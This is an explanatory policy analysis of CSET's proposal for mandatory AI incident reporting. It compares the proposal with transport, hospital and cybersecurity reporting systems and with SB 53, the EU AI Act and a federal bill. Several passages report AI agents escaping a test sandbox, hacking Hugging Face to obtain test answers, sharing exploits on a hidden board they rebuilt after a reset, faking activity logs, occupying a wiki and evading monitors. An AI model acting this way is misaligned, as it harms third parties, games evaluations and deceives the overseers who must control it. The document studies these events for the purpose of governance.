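# CSET's Proposal for Mandatory AI Incident Reporting and Its Transport and Health Models

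## What the CSET report proposes and which systems it draws on

Incident reporting means collecting facts about events that caused or nearly caused harm, so that people can find the causes and prevent similar events. It is routine in aviation, medicine, manufacturing and food safety. In January 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a proposal to make it compulsory for artificial intelligence. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) sets out nine categories of information, called key components, that a report should contain when an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. It also recommends an independent body to investigate serious cases. CSET expects that if regulators, developers and researchers all worked from the same list, their records would be consistent and they could share them.

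As in other fields, records of adverse events reveal patterns that no single case shows, and they help investigators with root cause analysis (working out the technical, human and organisational factors that produced an event). "Adverse event" is the health sector's term for harm associated with care or a medical product, whether or not anyone has established the cause. There is a further reason to keep such records for AI, whose spread Frase and Dixon, in *AI Incident Collection*, liken to a global experiment that somebody ought to be observing. Developers often test their systems before release, but a system may act differently in conditions the tests left out, so much of the evidence about its behaviour emerges only once people are using it.

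Most of the CSET report's vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. It defines a hazard as anything that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses. Dixon and Frase distinguish near misses from hazards. They define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not, by luck or because something intercepted it, and a hazard as an unsafe condition that has not yet produced an event. For example, a self-driving car running a stop sign is an incident if the car hits someone and a near miss if the junction is empty. A flaw in the car's sign recognition is a hazard before either happens.

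Dixon and Frase often use "AI incident" for both incidents and near misses, so their phrase "mandatory AI incident reporting" includes near misses. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), the field had no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

### Why news stories are not enough

Before CSET took up the subject, two databases were already trying to collect publicly known AI harms of every kind, according to Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents by September 2023. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), begun in 2019, had more than 1,100 entries by July 2023. Both rely on the public to submit media stories, which editors then check and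 classify.

Because reporting is voluntary, nobody knows which incidents are missing. Hoffmann (2025) used the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,200 incidents, for a later CSET study, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, and warned that the database overrepresents events that grab attention or touch on a current public debate. Less conspicuous harms, such as those that arise when an otherwise working system is used in an unsuitable setting, are probably undercounted. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort a daily feed of news into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, but the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the result is likely only a subset of what happens. Reliance on press coverage also makes trends hard to interpret. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, gives a 50 per cent year-on-year rise in reports to the AI Incident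 Database from 2022 to 2024, but this could reflect more harm, more journalism about AI, or both.

The databases are also hard to combine. AIAAIC sorts harms by whether they fall inside or outside the organisation that built or deployed the system. The AI Incident Database uses two other classifications, one of them CSET's own. Dixon and Frase concluded that researchers can't draw parallels between the two collections because their definitions conflict.

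The existing databases also lack technical detail. Dixon and Frase examined four of them for the 2025 report and found the names of systems and deployers but much less about the models, training data or evaluation data, and no systematic way of grading severity. Journalists can often establish what a system did, but usually cannot find out how its developers trained it or what their evaluations showed. In 2023, for example, journalists could establish that the US National Eating Disorders Association had taken down Tessa, a chatbot that had reportedly given harmful diet advice to people seeking help, but such technical information would usually have been out of their reach. More volunteers could not supply the missing facts, because developers hold them and often do not publish them. The proposal would therefore oblige companies to hand over technical documentation.

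### From a hybrid framework to a reporting template

CSET made its case in two steps. The report of March 2024 dealt with the structure of a reporting system. Dixon and Frase distinguished three routes by which a report can reach an outside body:

- Under mandatory reporting, the law requires organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency.
- Voluntary reporting invites organisations and professionals to come forward, often under clear guidelines.
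- Citizen reporting takes in the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

Each reporting route misses things when it operates alone, so CSET proposed a hybrid framework that combines all three. The framework would also be federated, by which CSET means that one central authority sets minimum requirements, and agencies and other bodies adapt them to their own fields. The duty to report would fall on AI actors, the people and organisations involved in a system's life cycle, such as its developer, provider, deployer or operator.

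The 2024 report drew on health care, transport and cybersecurity. It used health care largely as a warning, because American states had adopted different versions of the same list of serious medical events, which made national figures hard to compile, and voluntary schemes had missed many cases. It used transport as a working example of how investigations can inform safety rules. In cybersecurity, Dixon and Frase saw a government moving from voluntary standards to legal duties after years of incomplete information.

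The CSET report ends with four recommendations: a federated hybrid framework, a standard classification system, an independent investigation agency, and research into automatic data collection like that of an aircraft's flight recorder. A sequel covers what an incident report should contain.

The January 2025 report is that sequel, and its list of key components addresses the classification task. The report recommends that regulators and other oversight bodies publish reporting formats based on the list, adapted to their own domains. It also recommends that government create an investigation agency, similar in role to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), to uncover facts that nobody could know when an incident was first reported. The flight-recorder idea does not reappear among the recommendations. The list is mainly for mandatory reporting, but Dixon and Frase suggest that voluntary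 schemes use it with optional fields and that the public get a shorter form.

### How CSET chose the components

Dixon and Frase began with AI sources. They refer to twelve databases and documents in their text, but their appendix table lists fourteen (four databases and ten documents). Three of the fourteen come from the OECD and two from CSET itself. The rest include a White House budget office memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, a risk profile for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and academic papers on classifying failures and social impacts. None of the fourteen was created for a national reporting system, and none contained every component that Dixon and Frase chose.

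Dixon and Frase then looked at seven reporting systems from other sectors, to see what those systems record and what the AI sources lack. To make the final selection, a component had to be easy for many kinds of organisation to use, adaptable as AI changes, and useful to policymakers and researchers. Their preference for simplicity comes partly from medicine, since they support it by citing two articles on patient-safety reporting.

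This is a reasonable way to draft a template, but Dixon and Frase give no scoring method that another team could repeat, and they did not test the template on real incidents. Their claim that the components are easy to use therefore rests on their own judgement. The OECD developed its 2025 reporting framework in a similar way, cutting 88 candidate criteria to 29. Its four main sources were three AI resources and a product recall portal, so the comparison with transport and hospitals is particular to CSET.

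### The seven systems from other sectors

Two of the seven systems belong to the NTSB, the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Three come from health care and two from cybersecurity.

- **NTSB, aircraft accidents.** This system collects operators' accounts of accidents, which the NTSB defines by death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Federal rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, require immediate notice of accidents and of certain serious incidents, such as a flight control failure. A written report follows within ten days of an accident, under the eCFR's *Reports and statements to be filed*.
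- **NTSB, transportation accidents.** The wider system gathers information on significant accidents on highways, railways, waterways and pipelines, as well as in aviation and in the carriage of hazardous materials.
- **National Quality Forum, serious reportable events.** The Forum, a non-profit body, publishes a list of grave and largely preventable events in health care, such as surgery on the wrong patient. It is a standard for deciding what to report, and states and hospitals do the collecting.
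- **Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, common formats.** This federal agency provides standard definitions and forms for patient-safety events, which participating providers report voluntarily.
- **Joint Commission, sentinel events.** The Commission accredits hospitals and other health organisations. It collects voluntary reports of events that cause a patient's death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm.
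- **Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), incident reporting system.** CISA takes in reports of cybersecurity incidents, including those that federal civilian agencies have a legal duty to submit.
- **MITRE Corporation, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).** MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains a public list of known security flaws, with detailed technical data on each.

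The seven systems differ in kind, though they appear in a single table. The National Quality Forum provides a list of events, and the common formats are forms. CVE records weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, whether or not anyone has done so, and in CSET's terms these are hazards. Dixon and Frase exclude hazards from mandatory reporting, so CVE can serve as a model for technical detail but hardly for which events to report.

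From January 2027, the Joint Commission will adopt the National Quality Forum's revised list of 28 events and keep three of its own that concern violence against staff, according to the two organisations' *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026). Reporting to the Commission will stay voluntary. The change is partly meant to reduce the inconsistency that Dixon and Frase criticised in 2024.

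### What CSET borrowed

The proposal borrows most clearly from transport and health in its coverage of near misses and existing safeguards, the two components that Dixon and Frase say those sectors document more rigorously than the AI sources do. In hospitals, reports of near misses often outnumber reports of actual harm, which gives analysts far more cases to learn from. Dixon and Frase also use a medical source for their definition of a near miss, citing the World Health Organization's 2005 draft guidelines on adverse event reporting. Transport and health forms record what equipment, policies and procedures were in place when something went wrong, so an investigator can see which safeguards failed.

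Contextual information, such as when an event happened, how long it lasted and who was involved, is less clearly borrowed from the other sectors, because the AI sources already included it. Its use in those sectors confirmed that it was worth recording. The same is true of technical data.

Dixon and Frase follow existing systems in asking for information on severity, but they do not adopt those systems' scales. Transport and health systems grade outcomes from mild injury to death, and the grade helps determine the response, including whether anyone investigates. CVE entries have a severity score from zero to ten. The factors proposed for AI reports draw instead on a framework for identifying high-consequence uses of AI, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Dixon and Frase leave the design of a rating scale to later work.

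Dixon and Frase borrow only one institution from these sectors, a separate public body for independent investigations, and they explicitly model it on the NTSB. It would carry out root cause analysis, which is common practice in all three sectors.

Most of the remaining components come from the AI field. The seven categories of harm, which range from physical injury to violations of rights, are the OECD's. Frase had helped write a CSET scheme that divides harms into tangible and intangible, but she and Dixon preferred the OECD's because fuller categories would make the first years of data easier to analyse. The documents that would describe an AI system's design and training data come from machine-learning research, and the report points to UNESCO and OECD tools for assessing ethical impact.

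CSET's models do not include two agencies that readers familiar with American safety regulation may expect, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. The FDA collects reports of adverse events involving medicines and medical devices, but it appears in the 2025 report only for the nutrition labels it requires on food, as an analogy for the short, standard documents that should accompany AI models. In 2024 Dixon and Frase briefly described the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily report unsafe situations, but it is not one of the seven systems behind the 2025 list.

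## Which events would have to be reported

A legal duty to report needs a rule for deciding which events it covers. Dixon and Frase take theirs from the OECD, whose definition of an AI incident covers four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or group
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
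- harm to property, communities or the environment

Incidents and near misses involving these harms would have to be reported. Dixon and Frase suggest voluntary reporting for hazards, such as the release of an untested system to the public. They leave out systemic risks, such as a gradual homogenisation of ideology, and hypothetical ones, such as easier access to chemical or nuclear weapons. One sentence in their appendix treats events that "can plausibly lead to" harm as reportable, which is the OECD's wording for a hazard, but the main text clearly excludes hazards from mandatory reporting.

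CSET describes the components of its proposal as "intentionally high level", and its definition of an incident is just as broad. It has no severity threshold, so it covers a brief dip in share prices as well as a death. Dixon and Frase expect regulators to narrow the scope once they have more data. Starting with a broad scope makes sense in a young field, where nobody yet knows which small events foreshadow large ones. But companies would have to decide from the first day what to file, with little guidance from the definition.

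### How aviation and hospitals draw the line

The NTSB's notification rule, Part 830 of Title 49 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, starts with events that cause death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The event must occur between the time people board for a flight and the time they have all left. An injury is serious if it requires a hospital stay of more than 48 hours that begins within a week of the accident. Most broken bones also count, but a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose does not. Damage is substantial if it impairs the aircraft's strength, performance or handling and would normally require major repair, so dented skin does not qualify.

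Part 830 also lists dangerous events that operators must report even when nobody is hurt, such as an in-flight fire or an illness that leaves a required crew member unable to work. The operator doesn't have to judge whether an accident nearly happened, because the regulator has already decided which events are serious enough to report.

Under the National Quality Forum's standard, an event is reportable only if it is on the Forum's list. The 2011 edition had 29 serious reportable events, and to qualify, an event had to be unambiguous, serious and usually preventable. Some, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, are reportable whatever the outcome, while others, such as a fall or a medication error, are reportable only if the patient dies or is seriously injured.

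Both methods work because the harm is usually visible and people know what normal operation looks like. An investigator can see a bent wing, or check a consent form to find out which knee the surgeon should have operated on. Regulators have also learned from decades of accidents which failures tend to come before a disaster. The FDA relies on similar knowledge when it requires manufacturers to report device malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

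Often, neither condition holds for AI. Someone turned down for a loan by an algorithm may not know an algorithm was involved, and no specification lists the correct answers for a general-purpose chatbot. A closed list would also become outdated quickly. One written in 2022 would probably not have included AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) breaking out of a test environment to hack another company, which happened in 2026.

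### The case for near misses

Dixon and Frase argue that near misses differ from incidents only in their outcome and are more common. Studying them should therefore reveal causes sooner, and may show what prevented the harm. The argument also depends on somebody noticing that harm almost occurred, a premise they leave unstated.

The claim about shared causes has some support in AI. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reconstructs how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents in separate test runs had turned an internal software tool into a message board, where they posted working exploits for one another. OpenAI found the board, reset it and closed the vulnerabilities behind it. A model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days, and the renewed sharing eventually led to the breach. The first board had done no known damage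 outside OpenAI, but it arose in the same way as the board that led to the breach.

But small events do not always have the same causes as large ones. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official, claimed in 1931 that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Safety researchers have long disputed the inference that preventing the small events will prevent the serious ones. Reports of chatbots inventing legal citations may likewise be of very little help in understanding why a chatbot would hide its actions from its developer.

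CSET's definition of a near miss may cover too many AI events. It includes events in which something intercepted the harm, such as a hospital pharmacist catching a wrong dose. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated filters that AI providers use to screen what users type and what models answer. Read literally, CSET's definition counts every dangerous answer that a filter blocks as a near miss, and a large provider could have thousands of those a day.

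Dixon and Frase exclude issues and risks because too many reports could overwhelm the system. The same reasoning supports leaving out hazards, since unsafe conditions are common and there is no obvious moment to report them. But near misses would still have to be reported, and there could be too many of those as well. A regulator could ask for monthly totals of near misses stopped by routine safeguards, and for full reports only when an unusual safeguard or luck prevented the harm, but CSET's report doesn't include such a rule.

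The unstated premise that people can recognise a near miss is the weakest one for AI. A pilot knows when another aircraft has passed too close, and a nurse can check a syringe against a prescription. According to Küsters, OpenAI's monitoring for such behaviour missed the agents' activity, which was discovered about two months later through an unrelated outage. Küsters argues that reviewers may recognise suspicious reasoning in a single record afterwards, but that a monitor reading millions of records during operation cannot reliably detect it.

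In another case, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made roughly 18,000 posts there. Outside researchers found them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Automated monitors can miss even incidents that have already happened. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. They add that AI, unlike mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for watching for near misses.

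Near misses are easier to recognize when an AI system has a narrow task and an agreed standard of performance, as in driving or reading medical scans. If companies had to report near misses involving general-purpose models, they would mostly report the ones their monitoring was good enough to find. A company with poor monitoring would then have fewer to report and might look safer.

### Testing the definition on CSET's examples

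Traffic law specifies what the driverless car at the empty junction should have done, and its sensors would probably have recorded what it did. Dixon and Frase call the event a near miss, but it doesn't fit easily with their appendix, where a near miss involves "imminent potential for harm". Nobody was close to injury. Under a strict reading of that phrase, the event is evidence of a hazard rather than a near miss, while a loose reading would make every missed stop sign reportable. A list of reportable events like the NTSB's would settle the matter by naming the event.

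CSET's example of an incident is a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market in May 2023. The image qualifies even though nothing malfunctioned, because the definition covers use as well as malfunction, and indirect as well as direct harm. If traders had ignored the image, it could have counted as a near miss, as could any convincing fake that fooled too few people to cause harm. The company that made the image generator would often have no way of knowing whether an image had caused harm or nearly done so.

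The breadth of the definition is more useful in the case of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain whose face recognition system disproportionately misidentified women and Black, Latino and Asian shoppers as likely shoplifters. Dixon and Frase identify harm to fundamental rights, psychological harm and economic loss in this case. A rule limited to physical injury and property damage would probably have missed it. Each shopper could see only their own case, and the bias became visible only when somebody compared errors across groups. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents treats such systems similarly. Rights violations are reportable only if they are significant and on a large scale, and one example is biometric identification that frequently misidentifies people from certain backgrounds, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for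 serious AI incidents*.

### One incident or many

Rite Aid's system could count as one incident or as one for each shopper it misidentified. The gap between the two counts can be much larger for chatbots. Suppose a chatbot holds ten million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice about medication in one of every 100,000. That single flaw would produce 100 dangerous answers a day. CSET's definition permits either count, because it includes both an "event" and a "series of events". Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents among the field's open problems.

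Aviation has a natural unit for counting incidents, the accident to one aircraft on one flight. Hospitals usually count by patient, and the CVE list of security flaws has one entry per flaw, however many attackers exploit it. An AI defect spreads like a software flaw but may harm people one at a time, as a medical error does. Dixon and Frase's template has a field for the dates of the first and last known incidents, which suggests that one report may cover several cases. They give no rule for grouping cases.

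The OECD's monitor has at least three entries for the Hugging Face breach, so counting entries would overstate the number of breaches. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) dates from 21 July. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) followed a week later, and *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) followed in August.

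How incidents are counted can also determine whether a law applies. California's threshold for catastrophic risk refers to deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident, so splitting a series of harms into separate incidents could keep each one below the threshold. Grouping reports by the underlying flaw would give better figures on trends, but a company may not know the cause when it files, so regulators would need to let companies merge or split reports later.

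### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

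The breach is an incident under CSET's definition, which covers the development of AI systems and therefore includes agents in an internal test. Arnold and Llerena describe a real cost to an uninvolved third party, which fits harm to property. The OECD's monitor, whose labels are machine-written, also classes the breach as an incident, and its August entry lists direct harm to property. A regulator who doubted that unauthorised access alone harms property would still have a strong case for calling the breach a near miss, which CSET would also make reportable.

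California reached a different result under SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable models). An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

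SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical values that determine its behaviour), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
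- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation meant to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the deception trigger could apply, since the breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the evaluation exception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had set out to elicit hacking on a specific task rather than an attack on a real company. They found a material increase in catastrophic risk the hardest requirement to show. When they wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had hidden their actions. In late August METR, a non-profit evaluator, reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case for deception but does not settle whether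 catastrophic risk materially increased.

Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that a company may have to investigate to establish deception or increased risk, although reports are meant to supply that information. OpenAI later asked California to toughen the AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

In Europe, OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable there. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and sets no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the hacking of a company can qualify more easily than in California.

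Küsters thinks the breach probably falls outside the EU reporting duty. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to an internal research model that it never released. OpenAI's disclosure does not settle whether the duty applied, because a company can tell a regulator more than the law requires. Euronews described the documents OpenAI provided as voluntary, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), and the AI Office judged them insufficient.

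In October, the Commission asked for more information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations but still assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the events could count as a failure of risk assessment despite the research exemption.

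The European threshold is uncertain in other cases too. OpenAI filed an incident report on the German wiki, although its agents stole nothing there and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. It had filed no formal report on the RubyGems security incident when a Commission spokesperson spoke to Euractiv. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The wiki case would also be hard to classify under CSET's definition. It was an incident if taking over an abandoned website harms its owner's property. Otherwise, a regulator would have to decide whether worse harm had been close enough for a near miss.

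### What the laws and the federal bill cover

Sidhu and colleagues report that New York's RAISE Act originally had its own thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, but lawmakers amended it to adopt California's definition. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena. The EU AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, and for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

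| Law or bill | What triggers a report | Near misses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from misuse of weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; certain deception by a model | Only through the deception trigger | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same definition as California | Same as California | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Article 73) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | No | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
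| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | "Serious incidents", with a code of practice that also covers cybersecurity breaches | No general duty | Duty since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal bill) | Attempts to escape human control; theft of weights; specified dangerous capabilities | Yes, if only luck or outsiders prevented serious harm | Introduced in June 2026; not law |

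The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) differs most from the state laws. It would cover only models that the Secretary of Commerce designates as significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers would have to report those models' attempts to evade oversight, deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems, even if no one was harmed. Representative Moran introduced the bill three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

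The bill covers a risk that CSET's proposal leaves out, but it defines near misses more narrowly. A developer would have to report a model's ability to help people make biological or nuclear weapons, even if nobody had used it that way. Dixon and Frase exclude easier access to such weapons as a hypothetical risk. Under the bill, an event counts as a near miss only if serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck or other circumstances unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. This would keep out routine filter blocks, but regulators would also learn less about safeguards that worked, and CSET wants near misses reported partly for that information.

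If the bill had been in force and the Secretary had designated the models, the Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable as an attempt to gain unauthorised access. The bill exempts behaviour that a developer elicits solely through an evaluation meant to produce it, but only if the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. The exemption probably would not have applied, because OpenAI wanted its agents to attempt hacking tasks inside a sandbox, not to attack a real company.

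Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what an event could teach the government or the public about risk. The events they suggest include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. They would accept a wide range of reportable events if the first report was short, but would require more burdensome disclosures for only a narrow range. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) finds no general US duty at present to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not caused concrete harm. A company that discovers such behaviour in testing may therefore have no clear obligation to tell the public.

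## Who would report, and to whom

Dixon and Frase want "relevant AI actors" to report incidents to an independent external body, which could be a government agency, a professional association or another oversight body. The public would report through a separate channel. The UNESCO definition of an AI actor that they quote includes end users, but one passage of their 2024 report puts the duty on "AI system providers and operators". The 2025 template has fields for an incident's provider, operator and deployer. Neither document specifies which of the three parties must file if a hospital uses one company's software built on another company's model.

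The two reports recommend prompt reporting but set no deadline, though Dixon and Frase had precedents in their 2024 survey, which covers American cybersecurity rules that require notice within one, 24, 36 or 72 hours. The reports propose no penalty for failing to report, and they don't address whether a court or regulator could use a company's incident report against it. Dixon and Frase also leave open whether those who report incidents may stay anonymous.

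### The evidence for compulsion

Dixon and Frase support a legal duty to report mainly with two comparisons. Between 1998 and 2003, New York's mandatory hospital system recorded 11,028 adverse events. Over a similar period, the Joint Commission's voluntary system received 176 reports from the state, about one for every 63 events recorded by the mandatory system.

The two systems may have counted different things. The Commission asks for reports of only the most serious events, and Dixon and Frase do not say how many of New York's reported events were that serious, or how many of the state's hospitals the Commission accredited. But even if only one in ten met the Commission's definition, New York's mandatory system would have recorded six times as many such events as the Commission did. Underreporting probably explains part of the gap, but these figures aren't enough to determine how much.

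Dixon and Frase also credit the New York data with making patients safer. Analysis of procedures performed on the wrong patient or body part led to new protocols in 2001. Such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, though a drop of that size could easily be chance.

Dixon and Frase also make a mistake when they compare 103 "registered providers" in a federal programme with the country's 6,129 hospitals to show how few hospitals report voluntarily. The 103 come from a list of patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse reports from health providers. One organisation can serve many hospitals, so the figure doesn't show how many hospitals take part. The federal agency's warning that its data are not a representative sample is better evidence against relying on voluntary reports.

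The second comparison is with car safety. Between 2016 and 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. It made reporting compulsory in June 2021 and then recorded 522 crashes. Dixon and Frase date these from July 2021 to May 2023, but the end date must be wrong because the summaries they cite were published in June 2022.

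The two numbers measure different things, although the shorter period makes the rise look steeper. NHTSA chose to investigate the 42 crashes, whereas companies had to report the 522, which include crashes involving automated driving as well as driver assistance. Dixon and Frase do not adjust for the number of equipped cars or the distance they travelled. NHTSA has also acknowledged that some companies confused the two kinds of system in their reports.

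A legal duty does not guarantee full reporting either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. It still recommends mandatory reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users, much as CSET does.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) supports starting with a voluntary federal system, which it expects to inform policymakers while preserving innovation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an existing voluntary agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how the companies use the agreement, and an exchange among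 companies would not meet CSET's requirement of an independent recipient.

### What the crash-reporting order requires

The NHTSA order is more useful to CSET's case as a model for a reporting rule than as a source of statistics. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) names the manufacturers and operators it covers in an attached list, so those companies did not have to work out whether it applied to them. The list had 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

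Originally, a company had one day to report a serious crash if the automated system had been in use in the 30 seconds before it. A crash had to be reported this way if someone died or was treated in hospital, a vehicle was towed away, an air bag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. The company had to send an update within ten days. Companies using autonomous vehicles also filed monthly reports on lesser crashes, according to the trade publication Fleet Maintenance.

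NHTSA has since relaxed the order. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes a five-day deadline for less serious crashes from May 2023. A third amendment, in 2025, extended the five-day deadline to fatal crashes and removed tow-aways from the general list of reporting triggers. Crash counts from before and after these changes are therefore hard to compare.

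According to Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), companies reporting crashes to NHTSA could claim confidentiality only for the system's version, the narrative of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for. Companies that failed to report could face penalties and a civil action. An AI regulator could likewise name the few companies that build the most capable models, but it could hardly list every business that builds on those models.

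### Confidential reporting in aviation

Proposals for AI incident reporting often take as a model the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, for example, can report the error to NASA, which has no power to fine or ground anyone. NASA's analysts may call the pilot for more detail. They then remove identifying information, add the account to a database and return a slip that proves when the pilot filed.

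The slip matters if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The agency can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

The system has received more than two million reports since it began in the 1970s, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim. They attribute the system's success to these protections, to NASA's independence from the regulator and to the industry's early involvement in the design. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers and runs some of them with labour unions.

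The model has worked less well elsewhere. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left. The AI industry has almost no unions to help run such a programme, and its developers compete fiercely and share little technical information.

A confidential channel for AI companies' staff might still work, since an engineer who notices a model disabling its monitoring is in much the same position as the pilot. Hiding the engineer's identity would be harder, because perhaps a dozen people know the details of a particular training run, while thousands of pilots fly similar routes.

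### Divided duties in medicine

The FDA assigns reporting duties along the supply chain for medical devices, which CSET's proposal does not do for AI. A hospital that learns a device may have contributed to a death has ten working days to tell the FDA and the manufacturer. It normally reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then generally has 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA. Importers also have duties, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. For medicines, the legal duty falls mainly on manufacturers, and clinicians and consumers may report voluntarily.

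Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, submit 90 per cent of the reports in the FDA's central database. The agency publishes much of what it receives, so outside researchers can look for patterns. But Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that reports alone cannot show how large a risk is. Fifty reports would suggest a much higher risk for a device used a thousand times than for one used ten million times.

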